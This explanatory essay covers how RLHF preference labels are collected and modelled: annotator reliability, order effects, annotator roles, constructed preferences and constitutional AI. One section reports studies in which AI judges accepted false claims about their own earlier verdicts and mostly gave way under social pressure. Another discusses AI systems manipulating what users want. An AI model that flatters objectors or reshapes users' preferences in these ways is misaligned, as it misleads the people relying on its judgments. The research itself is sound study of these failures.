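Someone who clicks at random has a β of zero, and the reward model learns nothing from her labels. In some versions β can differ between topics, which would suit the former nurse who judges replies to patients consistently and summaries of trade disputes erratically. But a single β per annotator makes someone who consistently prefers blunt replies look unreliable if most people prefer warm ones. Personalised reward models avoid this by fitting different scores for different annotators, but they need many more labels from each.

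A reward model can account for Carla's habit of choosing the first reply by adding a number c to the score gap when A comes first and subtracting it when A comes second. Carla chooses A 75% of the time when it comes first and 25% of the time when it comes second. If the developer randomises the order, the best fit is a gap of zero between the replies and a c of 1.10, which reproduces those percentages. If the order were fixed, no calculation could separate the gap from c.

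The same approach can represent some constructed preferences. If mentioning the user makes Ben think more about feelings, and the developer records which wording he saw, the model can estimate a separate gap for each wording. The estimates will be good if the developer assigned the wordings at random, but they won't show which gap to train on.

| Method | What it can represent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
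| One flip rate for all labels | Random clicks and slips | Any pull in one direction |
| Flip rate that varies by pair | More mistakes on long or difficult pairs | A pull towards the longer response, unless the model includes which one is longer |
| Reliability for each annotator | People with no view who click at random | Consistent minority tastes |
| Separate scores for each annotator | Lasting differences between people | Preferences that change with the question |
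| Terms for order and wording | Preferences that shift with recorded conditions | Influences that nobody recorded or varied |

Liu, Shi and Sun also describe ways to make training more cautious when the scores are uncertain. A developer can train several reward models and average their scores, or subtract a penalty from a response's score when that score is unreliable. This helps when the reward models make different mistakes. If they all learned from the same hurried annotators, they will probably all score the longer reply higher, and the penalty will be small where the labels are wrong.

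### Telling AI judges that they chose the other response

Many developers now use an AI model instead of a person to judge responses. Wu tested fifteen such judges on 200 pairs each. After a judge chose a response and explained why, Wu calmly thanked it for preferring the *other* response and asked it to elaborate. Nine judges accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0%.

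The judges had a much easier task than Wu's human participants because their earlier answers were still in the conversation. To see how much they relied on that text, Wu repeated the test with only their choice in the record and no explanation. Acceptance rose significantly in four judges and stayed near zero in six, while one showed the opposite pattern. The surge to over 50% mentioned in the paper's summary refers to DeepSeek-R1, whose rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

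Social pressure had a much larger effect. In another version, the message correctly stated which response the judge had chosen, but added that the other was much better and that the judge should reconsider. Wu excluded two judges from this comparison because of a coding error, and the median judge among the remaining thirteen gave in 91.4% of the time. So most judges could identify the response they had chosen but changed their verdict when someone objected. That matters for a chatbot giving advice, but less for automated labelling, where nobody normally argues with the judge.

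Wu also reports that judges were more likely to accept the false record when their first preference was weak. He counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the original human label. This measure is doubtful because a judge can disagree with an annotator and still have a strong preference.

The judges included GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 and Qwen3, all released in 2024 or 2025, and several were small, cheap models even then. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on models released in 2026. Two recent papers test related weaknesses. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight AI judges compare responses containing advertisements, then swapped the order of the responses. On average, 31.4% of verdicts did not change as they should have, and even the best judge failed 24.4% of the time. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026)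 found that judges of answers about images changed their verdicts when a plausible explanation accompanied the answer, even without pressure from a user.

Swapping the order is a better test for labelling than Wu's, because it measures whether the verdict itself is stable. The second verdict should come from a fresh conversation, because a judge that can see its first verdict may look more consistent than it is. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran et al., 2025) found that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer it could see, but only when the answer was presented as its own and not another model's.

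### A consistent judge trained on inconsistent people

Even if a future AI judge gave the same verdict regardless of the order of the answers, the wording, or what anyone said to it, this wouldn't show that the people who labelled its training data had settled preferences.

A reward model performs a fixed calculation, so it gives the same text the same score every time, however erratic its training labels were. Ana, Ben and Carla each produced a score gap of 1.10 when model A's reply always came first. Three reward models trained on their labels would all score the warm reply higher every time, so each would be more consistent than the person it learned from. Even the reward model that Wu trained on 50% flips would give identical scores in a repeat test.

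An inconsistent AI judge wouldn't show that people lacked preferences either. It might be sensitive to order because of how it processes long texts, even if every annotator had firm views.

AI judges could still help to show how much the labels depended on how the questions were asked. A developer could randomly assign annotators to two wordings of the same question, train one reward model on each set of labels, and compare how the models rank new responses. The developer would also need to train pairs of reward models on random halves of the labels from a single wording, to measure how much two models disagree by chance. If the models trained on different wordings disagreed clearly more than that, the wording had changed what they learned.

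## Arguments about what preference labels should represent

A preference formed during labelling may be as harmless as a diagnosis that a doctor works out during the appointment, depending on what the developer wants the label for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that annotators can have. They can extend the designers' own judgment to cases that the designers have no time to decide. They can supply evidence about some fact, including what a community thinks. Or they can have authority of their own, as representatives of the public.

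Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a certain senator is honest. The chatbot replies that it has no opinion and summarizes what his supporters and critics say. An annotator, Dana, must judge whether this reply is balanced or evasive. She has never thought about the senator, or about how chatbots should discuss politicians. At first she thinks it is fair to give both sides. Then she thinks of the user, who asked a plain question and got no answer, and marks the reply as evasive.

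### One label in three roles

If Dana's job is to extend the designers' judgment, her label is good when it matches what they would have said. Her lack of an earlier view may even help, since she has no opinion to set aside. It then makes sense to screen annotators for agreement with researchers and to ask them, "Which best fits company policy?" Coyne points out that designers who disagree with an annotator would then have no reason not to overrule her. But the designers may never have considered such a reply either. In that case Dana has no judgment of theirs to extend, and the researcher who writes the answer key may be forming a view on the spot, just as she did.

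Part of her question is factual. A reply that left out the senator's conviction for fraud would not be balanced. Dana can work this out during the task, and for this part only her accuracy matters. The developer should choose annotators who know the subject, and can usually take a majority vote. If 101 annotators each judge correctly 60% of the time, independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if misleading wording lowers each annotator's accuracy to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time.

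The developer may instead want to know whether most users would find the reply evasive. Dana could predict what other people think, or she could give her own reaction as one member of a representative sample. Her immediate reaction is good evidence if users will also be reading such a reply for the first time, but poorer evidence if she is reading her fortieth reply of the day, next to a livelier alternative. The developer should keep the percentages and not remove people for disagreeing, because a 55–45 split is the finding.

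Anthropic came close to treating labels as evidence in its 2022 work on helpfulness and harmlessness. Its researchers wrote that they mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit", and they did not filter workers by agreement. Coyne notes that the researchers also discussed hard cases with the workers in a Slack channel, which mixed their own judgments with the workers'.

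A single annotator has no authority over how a chatbot should behave. Coyne argues that a group of annotators can gain some authority if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. An annotator doesn't need a settled preference to take part, since legislators and jurors often form their views while deliberating. But the developer must not steer the annotators. If it asks them whether a reply "dodges" the question, it has already partly decided the matter itself. Coyne warns that a developer can seem to hand over responsibility in this way while keeping most of the control.

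| Role | When is a preference formed on the spot acceptable? | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | When it matches theirs | People who tend to agree with them | Which reply best fits company policy? | Majority |
| Evidence about a fact | When it is accurate | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Usually a majority |
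| Evidence about a community | When the community forms its views in a similar way | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | Would most people find this evasive? | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | When nobody has steered it | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to say this? | A moral question, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

Coyne would leave matters of style mainly to designers, judge offensiveness by community standards, and give political controversies to a representative group. The reply about the senator is mostly a political question. He recommends collecting labels separately for each kind of question because the annotators' roles conflict. A company can't claim that its annotators represent the public if it has dropped those who disagree with its researchers.

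The recommendation is sensible, but it leaves open whom the group should represent. The senator's constituents, the chatbot's users worldwide and everyone affected by the election might well give different answers. Someone also has to decide how much political balance should matter relative to style or accuracy. Coyne accepts that this decision raises the same question again, because designers, evidence or a representative group could settle it.

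Many instructions don't tell annotators which role they have. OpenAI told its labellers to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne thinks such an instruction leaves people unsure whether to apply company policy, public standards or their own. Annotators may therefore disagree partly because they understand their role differently.

### Checking the measurement first

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether labels record preferences before debating how to combine them. Averaging annotators' views and fitting a separate reward model to each annotator both assume that each annotator already has a view. If Dana's answers depend on which thought the screen prompts, a personal reward model built for her will capture the screen's influence rather than her taste.

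They also describe a problem that repeated questions can't detect. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another practical. Each could answer consistently, yet an average of their labels would not measure any one quality. The developer might train different models if annotators disagree because they value different things, but should fix the question if they are reading the word differently.

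This is a strong argument for testing labels before relying on them. But a label can only be valid as a measure of something specific, so developers need to decide on the annotator's role before they can test the labels. Because Dana wavers, she is a poor source on settled public opinion, but she might still apply a clear company policy very reliably or make a conscientious juror.

### Treating a 75% rate as the answer

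Bradley–Terry is a random-utility model, a type of model in which a person's choices vary from one occasion to the next. If Dana calls the reply balanced on 75% of occasions, a defender of these models would say that the developer should learn that rate rather than look for her one true answer. Many ordinary preferences are weak, and a developer who discarded every preference that wavered would be left with the opinions of the annotators least likely to change their answers.

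*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) handles variable answers differently, by estimating how reliable each annotator is and inferring a hidden correct label from the inconsistent labels. Yet it also acknowledges that most RLHF tasks are open-ended and lack the objective answers found in mathematics. It is hard to say what the correct label would be for the reply about the senator if thoughtful people disagree about it.

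The random-utility defence has its own weakness, because a rate depends on the mix of occasions that produced it. Suppose that Dana calls the reply balanced 90% of the time when she thinks of fairness to the senator, but 20% of the time when she thinks of the user's unanswered question. If the labelling screen makes her think of fairness on 80% of occasions, her rate is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%

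If people using the chatbot think of fairness only 40% of the time, and otherwise judge as she does, their rate is

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20% = 48%

The labels would show a clear preference for a reply that divides users almost evenly, even though Dana was sincere. The defence is therefore much stronger when labelling resembles ordinary use, or when the developer records how the two differ and can adjust for it.

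### Helping people build a judgment

In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) discussed surveys that ask what people would pay to protect a lake or clean the air. They argued that if people construct their values while answering, the survey's designers should work like architects, helping them build answers they can defend.

In one experiment, people compared the seriousness of various deaths with a standard loss to society. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. On average, the groups rated a death caused by alcohol at 0.91 and 0.89 times the standard. Taken literally, these ratings put the loss at $910,000 in one group and $8,900 in the other. Yet the two groups' average ratings of 34 causes of death had a correlation of 0.94. People seem to have had fairly clear views about which deaths were worse, but no sum of money in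 mind.

Gregory and colleagues think there is often no existing price for a survey to find, so they judge a survey by its procedure. It should cover everything that matters to people, leave out what is irrelevant, separate facts from values, ask the right question and give people few reasons to refuse to answer. In their method, small groups list the qualities that matter, score each option on every quality from 0 to 100, and weight the qualities by importance. The analyst then checks that the weights are consistent. For example, someone who thinks A matters twice as much as B, and B four times as much as C, should agree that A matters eight times as much as C.

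Suppose Dana compares the chatbot's neutral reply with one that says the senator has often misled voters. She gives accuracy a weight of 0.4 and divides the remaining 0.6 between fairness and directness.

| Reply | Accuracy | Fairness | Directness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Firm | 80 | 50 | 90 |

With a weight of 0.3 each for fairness and directness, the neutral reply scores 72 and the firm one 74. With 0.4 for fairness and 0.2 for directness, they score 78 and 70. The neutral reply scores higher whenever fairness has a weight above 0.32. Dana now knows what her verdict depends on, and the developer knows that a small change of emphasis would reverse it, neither of which they could have learned from a single click.

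Adding up scores works only if the value of one quality doesn't depend on the others. Directness probably fails this condition, because a direct answer that is false may be worse than no answer. Gregory and colleagues tell analysts to look for such problems, which takes time. They propose working closely with fewer than 100 people instead of surveying hundreds or thousands. AI developers couldn't do this for every pair of responses, but they could do it for a few contested policies.

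### Who designs the deliberation?

The main difficulty is that whoever designs the process influences the result. Somebody chose accuracy, fairness and directness for Dana to weigh. If they had split fairness into separate qualities for the senator, his critics and undecided voters, she might have given fairness more weight in total. Gregory and colleagues also suggest that analysts return to groups whose totals differ and ask whether small changes acceptable to each group would bring the totals closer. This may reveal a real compromise, but it also lets an analyst coax people into agreement.

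An AI system can also influence the preferences it helps people express. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a method in which a language model helps people clarify their values through conversation. The method assumes that reflection turns latent values into concrete preferences. But if a developer's own model asks the questions, its tendencies may affect the preferences the developer then uses for training.

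Gregory and colleagues offer several safeguards. Three to ten groups of people affected by a decision choose the qualities. The groups have different interests, so an environmental organisation and a chamber of commerce would both have a say. Experts supply the facts but don't decide what matters. Because the scores and weights are explicit, a critic can change one and see whether the conclusion still holds. The designer's influence becomes easier to find, though the designer still chooses the groups and the experts.

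*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends asking people for a judgment at the time and again once the consequences are visible. This would work well for advice about a presentation, since the user finds out how the presentation went, but less well for the reply about the senator, which may have no visible consequence. Later approval can also result from the influence itself. If a persuasive session convinced Dana that chatbots should be blunt, she may still approve of bluntness a month later because of that session.

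A stronger check would be to have rival teams each design a process and then randomly assign participants to one of the two, whereas deliberative polls usually give everyone the same briefing. If 70% of participants call the reply evasive after one team's process and 68% after the other's, the choice of team evidently mattered little. If the figures are 80% and 30%, the choice of team strongly affected the verdict.

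### Judging AI by what people come to want

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) applies the worry about influence to the finished system as well as to labelling. An AI can satisfy people by giving them what they want, or by changing what they want until it is easy to provide. A developer who measures only satisfaction can't tell which has happened. Kanwal and Tran therefore think developers should judge a system partly by how it affects people's preferences over time. The effect of a year of neutral replies on readers would then matter more than whether Dana likes one of them. Readers might learn to weigh evidence for themselves, or they might give up and go to a more opinionated source.

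One proposal would let a system pursue people's well-being only within five limits. The system should not set a person's immediate wants against her deeper commitments, shift her preferences too far, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. She should be able to endorse the outcome later. When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

To limit influence, they compare people's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, such as no AI or a human tutor:

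gap at time t = distance between preferences with the system and preferences under the baseline

The gap from the baseline must never exceed one limit, and the sum of the gaps over time must not exceed another. Suppose a chatbot increases people's taste for one-sided political answers by a point a week compared with the baseline. The weekly gaps are 1, 2, 3 and so on, so their sum reaches 55 in the tenth week, which breaks a limit of 50. Kanwal and Tran describe the limit on each gap as a limit on speed, but it caps only the gap's size, so it allows a sudden jump to just below the cap but not a very slow drift past it.

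Choosing the baseline is harder than choosing the numbers. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because leaving those preferences alone may do harm, and that somebody has to decide which changes count as improvements. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch without an experiment, and it relies on preferences that nobody can observe directly. They go too far in claiming that preferences are always constructed, since many people know what they like before anyone asks. But their argument depends only on the weaker claim that AI systems sometimes change what people want, and it is most persuasive for systems that people use every day.

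### Which constructed preferences deserve weight

What produced Dana's view matters more to whether it should count today than whether she held it yesterday. If she called the reply evasive because it appeared on the right of the screen, her label deserves no weight in any of Coyne's roles. But if she called it evasive because she realised that the user had to vote the next day, she had a relevant reason, and it doesn't matter that she thought of it only a minute ago.

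The right response is less clear if the word "dodges" in the question prompted her verdict. The word is loaded, but it may also have drawn her attention to a real fault she had overlooked. The developer could show her both wordings, explain that people answer them differently, and ask her to judge again. If she still calls the reply evasive and can say why, her view deserves more weight than her first answer. The developer shouldn't just show her the old answer and ask her to confirm it, because people readily approve answers they never gave.

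How much people should reflect before giving a label depends on the label's purpose. A developer who wants to know how users will react to a joke needs their first reactions, which an hour of discussion would distort. But when deciding how a chatbot should discuss elections, a developer has good reason to prefer views that people still hold after hearing the other side.

### Rules written in advance

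Developers increasingly put human judgment into written rules and leave an AI model to apply them. In constitutional AI, people choose a set of principles, and a language model uses them to compare responses. Lambert also covers rubrics, which guide AI feedback on particular prompts. A rubric for the question about the senator might give two points for covering the main criticisms and deduct three for offering an opinion. OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe at greater length how those companies want their models to behave. Under both, models should be even-handed on political subjects, but a person or an AI judge must still decide whether refusing to assess the senator is even-handed or evasive.

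Coyne's roles apply here too. When designers choose the principles, they extend their own judgment to new cases. The language model then provides something like evidence about what the words mean, based on its training text. In a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group chooses the principles, which gives them a better claim to public authority.

People who write rules for an AI judge can construct their preferences as easily as annotators can. Someone who writes a rule deducting three points for an opinion may have settled on that number in a meeting, after discussing whichever examples a colleague brought. The rule can then affect every response the AI judge scores with it, whereas one annotator's label hardly affects a reward model. However, outsiders can read a published rule and object to it, which they can't easily do with thousands of separate labels. Some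 researchers use a language model to extract principles from existing labels, a method called Inverse Constitutional AI. If the annotators favoured longer replies because they were in a hurry, the extracted principles may include a preference for length.

Members of the public who vote on principles face a version of Dana's problem. Most would probably agree that a chatbot should be balanced without having considered what that requires. Before adopting the principle, the organisers could show voters how an AI judge applies it to 20 real replies, including the one about the senator, and let them revise it. If voters who all approved of balance then split evenly over that reply, the developer would still need a decision about what balance means.
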